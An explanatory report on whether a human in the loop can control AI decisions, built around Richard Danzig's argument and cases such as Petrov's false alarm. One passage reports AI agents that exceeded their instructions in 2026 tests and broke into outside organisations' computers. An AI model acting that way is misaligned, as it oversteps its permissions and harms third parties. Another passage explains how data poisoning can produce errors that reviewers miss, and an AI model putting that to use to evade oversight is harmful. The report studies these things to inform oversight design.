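# Whether a human in the loop can control AI decisions when errors are opaque and complex

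## What a human in the loop is and what control requires

A human in the loop is a person who must approve a machine's output before it takes effect. Hospitals, police forces, benefit agencies and armies all use them. When someone worries about what an artificial intelligence (AI) system might decide, its operators often answer that a person will check. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, argued in 2018 that this answer is weak because errors can do as much damage as malevolence, and the systems are too complex and opaque for the person to catch the errors. Whether he was right depends a good deal on what the reviewer is able to do.

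*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool used in emergency medicine that analyses CT scans of the head for bleeding. It highlights suspect regions and gives a probability that the patient has a haemorrhage. A radiologist or emergency doctor then reviews the marked images and decides on treatment, usually in a hurry. Suppose the tool gives a low probability for a scan that shows a small bleed. The patient then depends on the radiologist to look closely enough to disagree. She is well placed to do so because she has the scan, years of practice in reading scans, and the authority to write a different diagnosis. If the hospital showed her only the probability, or allowed her ten seconds per patient, she would be less able to catch the error, even though she would still be in the loop and the hospital could truthfully say that a doctor approves every result.

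### In, on and over the loop

The loop is the cycle in which a system takes in data, produces an output and acts on it. With a human *in* the loop, the system acts only after a person approves. With a human *on* the loop, it acts unless a person who is watching intervenes, as when one supervisor monitors a fleet of driverless cars. If that supervisor falls asleep, the system keeps acting unchecked, whereas work that needs a reviewer's approval would stop and somebody would notice.

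Human *over* the loop is a looser phrase. It usually means a person who sets limits on what the machine can do, monitors its performance across many cases, and has it changed or withdrawn when the results are bad. This person doesn't handle individual outputs. Gaube and colleagues call a near equivalent systemic oversight. In their scheme, a radiologist who corrects one patient's report is doing real-time oversight, while a designer who watches for a decline in accuracy over weeks and eventually retrains the system is doing systemic oversight.

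Writers disagree about how much a person must contribute to count as being in the loop. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, include anyone involved in a particular decision that an algorithm helps to make, even people others would describe as on the loop. They deliberately don't require the person to be effective, because lawmakers so often put people into automated processes without making sure that they can do anything useful there. Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019), in *Strange Loops*, include only people with meaningful influence over particular cases, and treat the mere appearance of influence as a separate problem. The broader definition suits this report better, because requiring effectiveness would settle by definition the question of whether a human in the loop has any control.

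### The jobs a person may hold

Crootof and colleagues list nine roles for a human in the loop, some of which have little to do with accuracy. The most obvious role is corrective. A reviewer may be there to catch factual errors, or to adjust an output that is sound for most people but wrong for a particular person. For example, a program that estimates the risk of an operation may assume that blood transfusions are available, when the physician knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness who will refuse them. A reviewer may also be there to counteract bias, for instance by verifying the matches of a facial recognition system that misidentifies Black women more often than white men.

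Michigan's experience shows why people want humans in the corrective role. The state's unemployment agency ran a system called MIDAS, which accused benefit claimants of fraud, sent them questionnaires through mailboxes that often nobody monitored, and began to take money from their wages and tax refunds if they did not reply, all without human involvement. Crootof and colleagues report that a later audit found 93 percent of these accusations to be wrong, compared with 44 percent of those a person had reviewed. This was not a controlled comparison, and the reviewed cases may have differed from the others to begin with, so the gap is poor evidence of what the reviewers achieved. The 44 percent error rate is better evidence that human review can still miss a great many errors. After a class action, the state promised to involve a person in every finding of fraud.

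A person may also serve as a backup who takes over when the machine breaks down, as a pilot does when the autopilot fails (Crootof and colleagues call this resilience). A person may give reasons that the subject of a decision can accept or contest. Some people, especially in Europe, hold that letting an algorithm decide something important about a person is an affront to dignity, and that a human decision-maker removes or lessens that affront. A person may also be there to bear responsibility, slow down a fast process, preserve a job, help users deal with the system, or simply show that someone has done something about the risks.

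A reviewer who never catches a mistake could still do several of these jobs quite well, such as signing the letters, taking the blame and slowing the queue. Having responsibility without influence is particularly bad for the reviewer. The researcher M. C. Elish calls this position the "moral crumple zone", a term Crootof and colleagues borrow. The nearest human absorbs the blame for a failure, much as the front of a car absorbs a collision, and the organisation behind the technology is protected.

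The roles can also conflict, and institutions rarely state which ones they intend. Crootof and colleagues partly blame the assumption that combining people, who are better at tasks such as judging context, with machines, which are better at tasks such as repetitive work, gives the best of both. They call this the MABA-MABA trap, after the old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". The combination has faults of its own, such as botched handovers and information lost in the interface. Danzig's argument concerns error, so the corrective role, especially catching wrong outputs, matters most in what follows.

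### What the reviewer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the purpose of human oversight to be reducing risk. A person can reliably reduce a risk only if some available action would avert it (causal power), she knows that the risk is present and which action would help (epistemic access), she can decide on that action and carry it through (self-control), and she wants to do so (fitting intentions). If any one of these is missing, the oversight fails. They add that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible for an outcome, so effective oversight amounts to moral responsibility plus the right intentions. This implies that employers cannot fairly blame a reviewer whom they have left without the means of control.

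For someone who reviews machine outputs, one practical requirement of these conditions is information that does not come from the machine. If a faulty sensor feeds both the machine and the reviewer's screen, the fault will corrupt the output and the check in the same way, and the two will agree. A second sensor helps, as does a telephone call to the applicant or a look at the patient. But the machine's output can also influence how the reviewer interprets independent information. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a judge who sees a high score for the risk of reoffending along with the facts of the case. The score works as an anchor, and the judge becomes selectively aware of the facts that fit it.

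She also needs to understand enough to judge the output. Sterz and colleagues allow for ignorance of many details as long as the person knows what she must know to avert the harm. The radiologist doesn't need to know how the software weighs pixels, because she can read the scan herself. A loan officer reviewing a prediction that an applicant will default is in a harder position. He has nothing like the scan to check, and the machine may be his only source for why it expects a default.

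Time is the need that organisations most easily overlook. Crootof and colleagues cite US road-safety regulators, who found sixteen crashes in which Tesla's driver-assistance software, Autopilot, gave up control of the car less than one second before impact. The driver was formally in charge at the moment of collision, but nobody can take in a road scene and steer around an obstacle in that time, so the handover did not change the outcome. A shortage of time first limits what a person can know and then, in extreme cases, what she can do, as when the option to override an output expires before she can press the button.

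Control also requires power over the outcome. Sterz and colleagues separate real options from pseudo-options, which only seem to make a difference, such as pressing a stop button that does not work or raising objections that managers routinely disregard. An unattractive option is still real, so an employee who could halt a production line at great cost does have the power to halt it.

The last two requirements are competence and will. Sterz and colleagues leave competence out of their definition because, they argue, a competent person is just someone who knows what to do and is able to do it, which the other conditions already cover. That is fair as philosophy, but an employer still has to hire and train for competence separately. Conflicting duties and extra work can weaken a person's will to oversee a system properly. A manager who must fill a vacancy with the strongest candidate and also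 watch the hiring software for unfairness has two duties that can conflict. A reviewer who has to file a report every time she departs from the system's recommendation may stop departing from it. An overseer may also have bad intentions. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist who oversees university admissions and uses the power to override the system to push down applicants of colour whom it ranked highly.

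An organisation can meet all of these needs at first and later stop meeting them. The best-known cause is *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's output, or its failure to raise an alert, despite other available evidence. Sterz and colleagues point out that this bias develops most readily with machines that work well, and that it is reasonable at first for a person with other tasks to give less attention to a machine that is nearly always right. After a long period without bad consequences, the habit becomes what the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey call learned carelessness.

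Some writers on automation treat this as one part of a larger *control problem*. (In AI safety, the phrase usually means the difficulty of keeping a very capable system from acting against human wishes.) People's attention drifts when nothing happens for long stretches, and their skills fade when the machine does the work they used to practise on. An organisation has also often bought the machine because it decides faster or better than its staff, who must then somehow judge whether its decisions are acceptable. The problem is worst with machines that are very good but imperfect, because they fail too rarely to keep supervisors attentive but often enough to need supervision.

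### Meaningful human control

The phrase *meaningful human control* comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where the campaign group Article 36 used it to demand that humans, not computers, remain in control of decisions to use lethal force. Governments and scholars widely adopted it before anyone had worked out in detail what it meant. Roughly, it means that a person can understand and change the outcome, and is not just formally present. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) try to define it more exactly in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They first argue that presence is not enough, because a person who presses a button by reflex when a light comes on is in the loop and affects the result, but lacks the information or the options to steer it.

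Their account borrows from the philosophy of free will. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued that people are responsible for an action when the process that led to it was their own and would have responded to good reasons for acting otherwise. Someone with a severe phobia of open spaces may recognise a good reason to go out, such as helping a person in the street, and still stay indoors. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the same idea to combinations of people and machines and arrive at two necessary conditions.

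Under the *tracking* condition, the behaviour of the whole system has to vary with the relevant facts and with the relevant moral reasons of the humans behind it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain the idea with Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge and a story about tennis. A viewer watches Federer come close to beating Nadal in the Wimbledon final, leaves the room, returns to see Federer serving for the match, and switches off, sure that Federer has won. But rain had stopped play, and the broadcaster was showing last year's final, in which Federer also beat Nadal. Play later resumes and Federer does win. The viewer's belief is true and he has decent grounds for it, yet he does not know who won, because he would have believed the same thing had Federer lost. A machine can also give right answers without tracking the relevant facts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite an image classifier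 that told wolves from huskies without a mistake until someone noticed that it was responding to the snow in the background of the wolf pictures, and so would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

The *tracing* condition requires that responsibility for an outcome can be traced to at least one human in the chain of design and use. That human need not have been in control at the last moment. People hold a drunk driver responsible for hitting someone, even if he was incapable of steering at the time, because he chose to drink knowing that he would drive. Similarly, a pilot who lets a collision-avoidance system fly the plane for a few seconds can be responsible for the result if he failed to check beforehand that the system would let him do what he ought to do. If he checked properly but the designers had misunderstood their own product, the designers are responsible instead.

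Neither condition requires a reviewer who approves each output. The reasons that a system tracks may be those of its designers or of legislators, and an outcome may trace back to someone who left the company years ago. Having somebody in the loop is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for meaningful human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also grant that a system under such control isn't necessarily good, since it may track bad aims.

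### A test of the reviewer's control

Tracking applies to the people and the machine together, so it does not show what the reviewer adds. A very accurate machine with an inattentive reviewer might track the facts well without any help from the reviewer. To isolate the reviewer's contribution, one can ask whether she would have changed the outcome had the machine been wrong.

A reviewer who rejected every output would pass this test, so we must also ask whether she would have left the output standing if the machine had been right. The answer will normally depend on the kind of error. A radiologist may reliably dismiss a false bleed reported by the tool, but reliably miss a faint bleed that the tool also misses. The answer is also a matter of degree, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say of tracking in general, so somebody has to decide how dependable the reviewer must be for the purpose.

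A clerk in a benefits office who approves every recommendation her software makes has no control over the outcomes, even when every recommendation is correct, because she would have approved a wrong one too. If the software makes no mistakes for a year, no claimant loses money, no auditor finds a fault, and her record looks the same as that of a colleague who studied each case and found nothing to change. She lacks control whether she is lazy or has only forty seconds per case and a supervisor who frowns on overrides.

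An officer at an air-defence post can veto a machine's decisions and takes that duty seriously. But everything on his display comes from that same machine, including the radar track, the label for the aircraft, and the estimates of speed and height. If the machine draws an obviously wrong conclusion from good data, he may well notice, for instance when it labels as a missile something that moves at the speed of an airliner. If the data are wrong, he will see a consistent picture of something that is not there and approve it, however careful he is. He therefore passes the test for mistakes of inference but fails it for mistakes of input, which a second source of information might help him catch.

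The manager of a city's ambulance dispatch software can see its choices and has a street map, a radio and long experience, so she often knows when it has sent the wrong crew. But she can intervene only by switching the system off for the whole city. That is a real option in Sterz and colleagues' sense, and she would use it if the software began sending every ambulance to the same address. She would be wrong to use it for one bad assignment among hundreds of good ones, because the shutdown would hurt more patients than the error, so she knowingly lets the bad assignment through. She can stop the system when it fails completely, but she can't correct its ordinary mistakes. In Crootof and colleagues' terms, her employer has given her a resilience role and may be describing it to the public as a corrective one.

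### Petrov and the five missiles

The most famous human check on a machine took place shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, in an early-warning bunker south of Moscow commanded by Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov. Tension was high, and the United States was openly planning to deploy new missiles in Europe (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000, *False alarm, nuclear danger*). A siren sounded and a panel lit up with the word "launch" (Korducki, 2025, *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*). The computer, working from satellite data, rated its finding as highly reliable. The system then reported more launches, five in all (Sweeney, 2022, *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*), and the warning changed to one of a missile attack. Petrov's job was to report attacks up the chain of command. He took about five minutes to conclude that the alarm was false, and he said until the end of his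 life that he had relied more on gut feeling than on logic (WGBH, 2017, *The Unsung Soviet Officer Who Averted Nuclear War*).

Petrov was relying on more than a feeling. His training had taught him to expect hundreds of missiles in an American first strike, and the screen showed only a handful. He also had reason to distrust the equipment. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) describes him as a software engineer who spent most of his time fine-tuning the warning system's programs, and says the system had entered service in late 1982 before it was fully ready. Ground radar showed nothing, which is often cited as a further reason. But Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* says the radar would have picked up real missiles only minutes later, and if so, the lack of a radar signal was weak evidence at that moment. Petrov did not know what had gone wrong. Investigators later found that a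 satellite had registered sunlight reflected off cloud tops as a launch.

The Petrov case shows that a reviewer can reject a wrong output without being able to explain the error, provided he has grounds for doubt that do not come from the machine. Petrov had such grounds. He also had a technical understanding of the system that few operators could match, a few minutes to think, and the nerve to disappoint his superiors. The machine was wrong, and his judgment changed what was reported up the chain of command.

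Sources disagree about how much Petrov's decision mattered. Kania (2018) writes in *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare* that a more trusting officer in his place might have meant worldwide nuclear war. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, told Korducki that nobody would have launched anything based on that information. By his account, Petrov was several levels down the chain of command and could neither order nor stop a launch. Alerts moved up the chain automatically, false alarms were fairly common, and the leadership would have decided to fire only after direct evidence of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Podvig's account is more detailed than Kania's and is based on how the Soviet system worked. If he is right, Petrov controlled only what he reported, and there were other safeguards against a war.

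The test also shows a limit in Petrov's reasoning. He doubted the alarm mainly because it showed so few missiles, so he would have had the same reason to doubt a real attack with five. That reasoning would not have helped him recognize a false alarm that showed as many missiles as he expected in a real attack. Sweeney recounts that the United States had such a false alarm in 1979, when computer errors caused several military headquarters to receive warnings of 2,200 incoming Soviet missiles. An officer who judged by numbers alone would have believed those warnings. The Americans had begun to ready their bombers before radar and satellite reports showed that there were no missiles.

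One success also doesn't show how often a check succeeds. A reviewer who catches one false alarm in five has a one-in-five chance of catching the only one that comes, and if he does, his record looks the same as that of a reviewer who never misses. People also tell this story because Petrov judged the alarm correctly. It reached the West through a Soviet general's memoirs in the 1990s, and a general would have written much less about an officer who passed on a false alarm that someone higher up then discarded. According to Sweeney, Petrov was still convinced thirty years later that any of his fellow officers would have reported an attack. If he was right, the report depended on who was on duty that night, because the bunker, screens and rules were the same for all of them.

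## Danzig's argument that error matters as much as malevolence

Richard Danzig, a lawyer by training, was Under Secretary of the US Navy from 1993 to 1997 and then Secretary until January 2001. He has since advised the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. His doubts about the human in the loop come from *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report on a wider subject published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The charitable funder Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $260,000 for him to finish the manuscript, and later another $400,352 for him to take its ideas to officials in the United States and abroad.

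Danzig accepts that the American armed forces should want better technology than their rivals have. He denies that having it makes the country safe, and he expects the armed forces to lose control of some of what they build.

### How the pursuit of superiority can cost control

Danzig is concerned with technologies such as AI, synthetic biology and autonomous systems. He calls them complex, opaque, novel and interactive, and expects them to produce accidents, emergent effects and sabotage. An emergent effect is one that nobody designed and that arises from how several parts interact. For example, two trading programs may each work as intended and still wreck a market by reacting to each other's orders.

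Countries often buy superior weapons to deter enemies, who will probably not attack if they expect terrible retaliation. But the threat of retaliation does not make a sensor more accurate or a program less likely to fail, so deterrence discourages malevolence without changing the likelihood of accidents.

New technology also spreads as other countries steal it, copy it or develop it themselves. Danzig expects many of them to have lower safety standards than the United States and less money for safety. As more countries acquire the technology, more systems interact and more things can go wrong. A pathogen that escapes from a foreign laboratory can infect Americans, and a computer virus that another army releases by mistake can disable American computers. The United States could therefore lead in all these technologies and still run a greater risk of losing control than before. Danzig thinks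 nobody can reliably estimate how much greater, and he sees no way to eliminate the risk or even keep it from growing.

More complexity may not lead to more accidents. Airliners have become far more complex since the 1960s and also far safer. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* says that moving decisions from people to machines may reduce human error but is likely to introduce new kinds of mistake. Danzig gave a reasonable reply in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Why A ‘Human In The Loop’ Can’t Control AI*, a trade-press article about his report. Makers of self-driving cars can test them on public roads, but no army can rehearse what an enemy will do. Airlines have also had decades of flights and accident investigations to learn from, while the technologies that worry Danzig are new.

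Competition may add to the danger. A commentary from CNAS (2019) argues that the perception of an AI race would push every country to rush to deploy unsafe systems. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) objects that military spending on AI was far too small to count as an arms race, but agrees that belief in one could lead countries to cut testing short.

### Whether error is as important as malevolence

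"Error is as important as malevolence," Danzig said in the interview. He did not want to call it stupidity, because the people who make these mistakes are often quite smart, but nobody fully understands technology so complex and opaque. He had made a similar point about cybersecurity in a panel discussion reported by Just Security's *New Cybersecurity Primer by the Center for a New American Security*. He complained that technologists do not understand how people will use their technology, and that policymakers do not understand how much it has changed.

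Danzig did not explain what he meant by "important". If he meant that errors are as common as attacks, he probably understated how common errors are. An older article that the physicians' group IPPNW (2023) posted online cites a US General Accounting Office study, which found that human error contributed to 73 percent of the most serious American military aircraft accidents in 1994 and 1995. That figure shows how common error is among accidents, but it can't be used to compare error with malevolence because it excludes attacks. Most errors also do little harm, so their number is a poor guide to their importance.

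It is harder to say whether errors are as severe as malevolence. Rowan (2015), in *A Perfect Record*, points out that despite many close calls, no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident, and nobody has launched one by mistake or without authority. The US government deliberately dropped the two that killed people in war, on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. But errors with nuclear weapons have hurt people. According to Breaking Defense, American scientists underestimated the yield of a test at Bikini Atoll, and the fallout contaminated more than 600 people. The record also doesn't rule out a rare disaster. If the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion were 1% a year, the world would have had about an even chance of getting through seventy years without one.

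Danzig's claim is strongest as a claim about what planners neglect. He says that nobody can reliably estimate the risks of losing control, so he can't know that errors do as much harm as attacks. But he also says that the armed forces put immense energy into preparing for malevolence, and he wants them to move some of it to accidents. That would be sensible even if attacks did more harm, as long as an extra dollar spent preparing for accidents prevented more harm than one spent preparing for attacks.

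*Machine Failing* (2024) lends some support to the charge of neglect by tracing military accidents partly to flaws in how armed forces buy and develop software. CSET's *AI Accidents* makes a similar point about AI in general. It mentions false arrests after facial recognition errors, and notes that governments and businesses are preparing to use equally fragile technology where the stakes are higher. But planners have not neglected error in nuclear weapons. Rowan describes how safety technologies and procedures for these weapons improved over time, and Danzig takes nuclear safeguards as his model for other technologies.

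Sabotage is malevolent, yet Danzig lists it with accidents and emergent effects as something that complex technology will produce. This is presumably because complexity and opacity let a saboteur hide a change, which then looks like an ordinary malfunction. Data poisoning can work this way. An attacker slips misleading examples into a machine's training data, and the machine then makes mistakes that its owner may not be able to explain. A human reviewer is no better placed to catch these mistakes than ones caused by a bug, and she may be worse placed, because the attacker can choose mistakes that she is unlikely to notice.

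AI companies disclosed in 2026 that some of their agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had exceeded their instructions during tests and broken into outside organisations' computers. As far as anyone knows, no person wanted these break-ins, so they count as errors, and Danzig's phrase "emergent effects" describes them fairly well. But the agents took a series of steps toward a goal, much as a human intruder would, so defences against intruders, such as restricting access and watching for unusual activity, suit them better than the usual remedies for faulty equipment. The distinction between error and malevolence is therefore less useful here for deciding which defences to build, though it still helps in deciding whom to blame or deter.

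### Why the reviewer may not catch the error

In his report, Danzig calls the benefit of keeping humans in the loop "little and declining". The Breaking Defense article gives most of the reasons, though it mixes Danzig's views with the reporter's own. These reasons amount to four premises, each of which casts doubt on something a reviewer needs for control.

1. The reviewer depends on the machine for her information. The reporter observes that pilots, ships' captains and missile crews mostly see enemies on screens, after computers have already combined the data from radar, sonar and satellites. Such a person is not really an independent check on the machine. In the terms of Sterz and colleagues she lacks epistemic access, because a fault in the data misleads her along with the machine.

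2. She cannot follow the machine's workings. This is the limit to understanding that Danzig describes in his own words. It also takes away epistemic access, but in a different way, since she may have good data and still not know how the machine used them or what its warnings mean. Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) gives the example of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine introduced in 1982. An operator had to confirm its actions, but it often halted with poorly explained errors. Six patients received overdoses, and three of them died.

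3. The machine asks her too late. Danzig warns that by the time a decision reaches the operator, it is probably too late to prevent the harm. She may have only seconds, or other people may have settled the matter long before, when they chose the data, the design and the options on her screen. In either case she lacks causal power, because nothing she can still do would avert the harm.

4. She may lack the training. The reporter notes that military operators are often new eighteen-year-olds or officers who change jobs before they become experts. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who spent 35 years working on the Patriot missile system, drew a blunt conclusion, which Breaking Defense (2017) quotes: an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. The missing requirement is competence. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) adds that trained people can lose it again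 if they rely on automation and their skills fade.

Any one of these premises, if it held completely, would deprive the reviewer of control. In practice they hold to different degrees, and some are easier to remedy than others. An army can train its crews for longer, leave officers in their posts and install a second sensor. Opacity and speed are harder to remove because they often come with the abilities the army bought the machine for. That would explain why Danzig expects a human in the loop to become less useful, since faster and more complex machines can cancel out better training. The premises don't show that human review is useless. Petrov, for example, depended on a machine for his data, but he knew its weaknesses unusually well and had a few minutes to think.

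Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* goes further than Danzig, arguing that a rule requiring human control can make accidents more likely because it adds to the mental load of people already making decisions under stress.

Another of Danzig's reasons, which the interview article leaves out, is that people have caused disasters by rejecting correct machine judgments. Danzig (2022), in *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences*, recalls that *Technology Roulette* discussed such cases. His main example is the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By Danzig's account, the ship's computer system had concluded that the aircraft was not military, but the captain decided otherwise.

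Zimmerman (1988), in *Man in Loop Can Only Be as Flawless as Computers*, gave almost the opposite account, in which the computers classified the airliner as hostile and reported this to the captain. But he was writing only two weeks after the event, and the later official investigation did not resolve a mismatch between the ship's recorded data and what witnesses remembered, which somewhat supports Danzig's version. Danzig's other example, a Boeing 737 Max crash, is weaker. He says the software gave accurate recommendations that some pilots could not take in, but a faulty sensor had caused the aircraft's software to push the nose down.

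If Danzig is right about the Vincennes, the incident shows a different problem with human reviewers. The four premises explain why a reviewer lets the machine's errors through, but the captain added an error of his own. The remedies for these two problems can conflict, because a crew trained to doubt the machine may catch more of its mistakes but also reject more of its correct judgments.

### Retaliating against the wrong country

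One of the sample scenarios in the Breaking Defense article, devised by the reporter rather than Danzig, shows how the premises work together. A virus attacks the American power grid, and a cybersecurity AI attributes it to Russia when North Korea was responsible, but a human still decides whether to retaliate.

Suppose this person is the president, with full authority and a whole day to think. She may worry about escalation and do nothing, which would prevent an attack on an innocent country. But she would have made the same decision for the same reason if Russia had been guilty, so she has not caught the error. If she retaliates, she will attack the wrong country, however carefully she weighs the decision. She controls whether to strike, but the machine's answer in effect determines the target. Extra time won't help her unless she can use it to get evidence from elsewhere, such as intercepted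 messages or assessments by analysts who have not seen the machine's answer.

The scenario is a little extreme, because intelligence agencies would normally look for such evidence. A more likely danger is that they would look for it after the machine had named Russia, and would give too much weight to whatever evidence supported that answer.

The same case shows how error and malevolence can combine, since North Korea's attack was malevolent and its misattribution to Russia was an error. If North Korea had planted Russian-looking code to mislead the investigators, the misattribution would be malevolent too, but the president would see the same report. Such errors also weaken deterrence, because the threat of American retaliation gives North Korea little reason to hold back if it expects Russia to be blamed.

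### The Kaiser's question in 1914

Danzig's own example of a person who could not control a complex system dates from 1914. Armies then relied on railways, telegraphs, large mobilisation bureaucracies and quick-firing guns, which nobody had used together on such a scale. Whoever deployed a huge army first would have an advantage, so leaders felt pressure to move before their enemies. When the Kaiser asked whether Germany could fight Russia without also fighting France, his generals said no, because the mobilisation plan was so intricate that changing it would throw the army into chaos.

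The Kaiser was fully in the loop, since the army would march only on his order. If the generals were right, he could not get the limited war he was asking about, because the planners had ruled it out long before. If they were wrong, he could have had it but could not know that, because only the generals understood the plan. Either way, he could only give or withhold the order, like the dispatch manager who can only switch off her whole system.

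The analogy is a weaker example of error, because the mobilisation plan did roughly what its designers wanted and they had accepted its rigidity as a drawback. It better illustrates Danzig's claim that the final decision comes too late. The Breaking Defense article finds similar pressure in cyber weapons, which often depend on a particular flaw in the target's software. If the enemy starts to repair the flaw, the attacker must use the weapon soon or lose it. The article also suggests that an AI might have rewritten the Kaiser's plan fast enough to give him his option, though he might then have had to approve a plan that no human understood.

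### What Danzig would do instead

Because the human reviewer comes last, Danzig wants most of the effort to come earlier. He told Breaking Defense that designers should recognise how little they can rely on the human operator and build systems that limit the damage from failures and recover easily. As a warning, he points to the insecurity of digital information systems, which organisations came to depend on before they found that control was extremely expensive to add. One safeguard is a built-in off switch, such as the one that shut down Stuxnet, a virus aimed at Iran's nuclear programme, after a certain time.

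He also wants wide use of red teams, groups of outsiders who look for what the designers have missed. His report reproduces a checklist that Jason Matheny used for new programmes as director of IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services. Its questions include how long a major rival or a terrorist group would need to turn the technology into a weapon, whether the United States would regret developing it if someone stole it, and whether foreign intelligence services might misread the programme. A human operator's approval would not help answer any of these questions.

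Some accidents will happen anyway, so Danzig wants the armed forces to plan for them as they plan for attacks. Because other countries' accidents can harm Americans, he also wants the United States to help its opponents keep control of their systems through agreed reporting, shared controls, common contingency plans and treaties. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Report Warns of Inherent Risks in Cyber Technology*, an earlier report of his similarly recommended talks with Russia and China about the danger that insecure computers pose to nuclear command and warning systems.

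Danzig's precedent is nuclear arms control, which he considers imperfect but worthwhile. There are nine nuclear powers today, though many experts in the 1960s expected dozens. He admits nuclear weapons were the easier case, since a warhead can't copy itself or rewrite its own controls.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) agrees with Danzig that opaque and complex operations make meaningful oversight impractical, but proposes a different subject for the negotiations, suggesting that each country might insist that its adversaries keep humans in control of their weapons, even at some loss of efficiency. If Danzig's premises are right, a treaty that only required a person to approve each strike would not achieve much. The treaty would also have to cover what that person knows and how long she has to decide, which would be much harder for inspectors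 to check.

### From approving outputs to supervising machines

Danzig's 2022 paper treats markets, bureaucracies and machine learning as similar systems. Each reduces a complicated world to a narrow kind of input, such as prices, boxes on a form or pixels, and finds patterns in it without understanding what causes them. People have long experience with markets and bureaucracies, so Danzig looks to that experience for ways to control machines.

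Danzig argues that how much opacity matters depends on what a person has to do. A driver can use an automatic gearbox without knowing how it works. Someone whose application a machine is judging mostly wants it to take proper account of her circumstances. A partner, who has to combine the machine's output with things it can't consider, needs a much better understanding. His example is an officer who must decide whether to fire at an aircraft that a machine has identified as hostile. She can ask whether the country is at war and whether there are other options. Overseers, who design or regulate the machine, need to understand it best.

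Danzig thinks that a person and a machine together are likely to do better than either alone. He compares the pair to two-factor identification, since an attacker would have to deceive both. But he rejects the common view that important decisions need a human because humans judge better. People get tired, give in to pressure and do not seem to make fewer errors than machines.

This view is much more favourable than "little and declining". The two are compatible if partnerships work well only under demanding conditions, and Danzig sets such conditions. The machine must inform its partner without overloading her. She must know its strengths and weaknesses, understand that its conclusions are only probable, and have training closer to a pilot's than to a driver's. According to the four premises, military reviewers lack much the same things. The comparison with two-factor identification also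 fails if the reviewer gets all her information from the machine, because an attacker who deceives the machine also deceives her.

The larger change concerns oversight. Armies usually test equipment before they accept it and afterwards check mainly for wear. Danzig thinks they should oversee machines that keep learning the way organisations oversee junior soldiers and clerks. After a new clerk passes an examination, her employer puts her on probation, audits her work, and widens or withdraws her authority based on her record. Overseers should likewise give an intelligent machine its powers conditionally and never stop testing it. This resembles what Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight. It can catch a pattern of errors that no reviewer would notice in a single case, but only after some of the errors have taken effect, so it is a poor defence against a mistake that must not happen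 even once.

Time and money are further obstacles. Armies had centuries to work out how to supervise soldiers, but Danzig expects intelligent machines to spread far too quickly for that. He describes current priorities as tons for developing and buying the technology, pounds for training its users, and ounces for training its regulators. He expects this balance to change mainly after disasters, as it did in financial markets after the crashes of 1929 and 2008.

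Even with more funding, overseers would find these systems opaque. An expert can in principle trace every step of an ordinary computer program, yet repeated security breaches show that designers and testers keep missing flaws. Machine learning systems are harder still to check because their behaviour depends on their training data as well as their code. An overseer could read every line of the program and still miss the mislabelled examples that caused an error.

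## How opacity hides a machine's errors from its reviewer

A reviewer's control over a machine whose workings she cannot follow depends largely on whether she has some way to check its answers. A shopper can check a till receipt against her basket without knowing how tills work. One of Danzig's premises, that a reviewer cannot control a machine she cannot follow, is therefore false as a general rule. But it is close to the truth for many of the outputs that institutions most want people to review, such as predictions of what somebody will do.

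### Where opacity comes from

In *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell traces opacity to three sources. Companies and governments may keep a system secret, to protect a product or to stop people from gaming it. The people who deal with the system may lack the technical training to read its code. Or the system may come from machine learning, whose scale and form can make it hard to understand even for the engineers who built it. A neural network that recognises faces, for example, has millions of numerical weights, which a training procedure adjusted gradually until the outputs were right. Nobody chose the individual weights, and most of them mean nothing on their own.

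A court can order a company to disclose its formula, and an employer can train its staff or hire someone who reads code. Neither would help much with a neural network, because someone who had all its weights would still not understand it. Danzig worries mostly about systems like this. A reviewer may face secrecy, a lack of training and the network's complexity at once. A caseworker who uses a vendor's neural network cannot see the weights, would not know how to read them, and would not learn from them why the network flagged her client.

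Philosophers had already worked out a similar idea for computer simulations. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if she does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly the steps that bear on whether its result is justified. Which steps are relevant can vary, since a step that one mathematician needs to see in a proof may be too trivial for another to mention. Humphreys calls a process *essentially* opaque to a person if she could never know all the relevant elements, given the kind of being she is. He argues that most simulations are essentially opaque to us because they perform too many calculations too quickly for any person or team to reproduce or understand them all.

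This standard is strict, because a single unknown element makes a process opaque. A pocket calculator is therefore opaque to most of its users. Claus Beisbart proposed in 2021 that opacity is a matter of degree and depends on how hard it is for humans to know and understand why a method's outcomes arise. His account suits human review better, since no reviewer knows everything about her machine. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, objects that the usual accounts, including Humphreys's, attribute opacity to some limit of the person, such as a lack of skill. He argues that some of the opacity in simulations and machine learning does not come from such limits. If so, better training for reviewers would not remove it.

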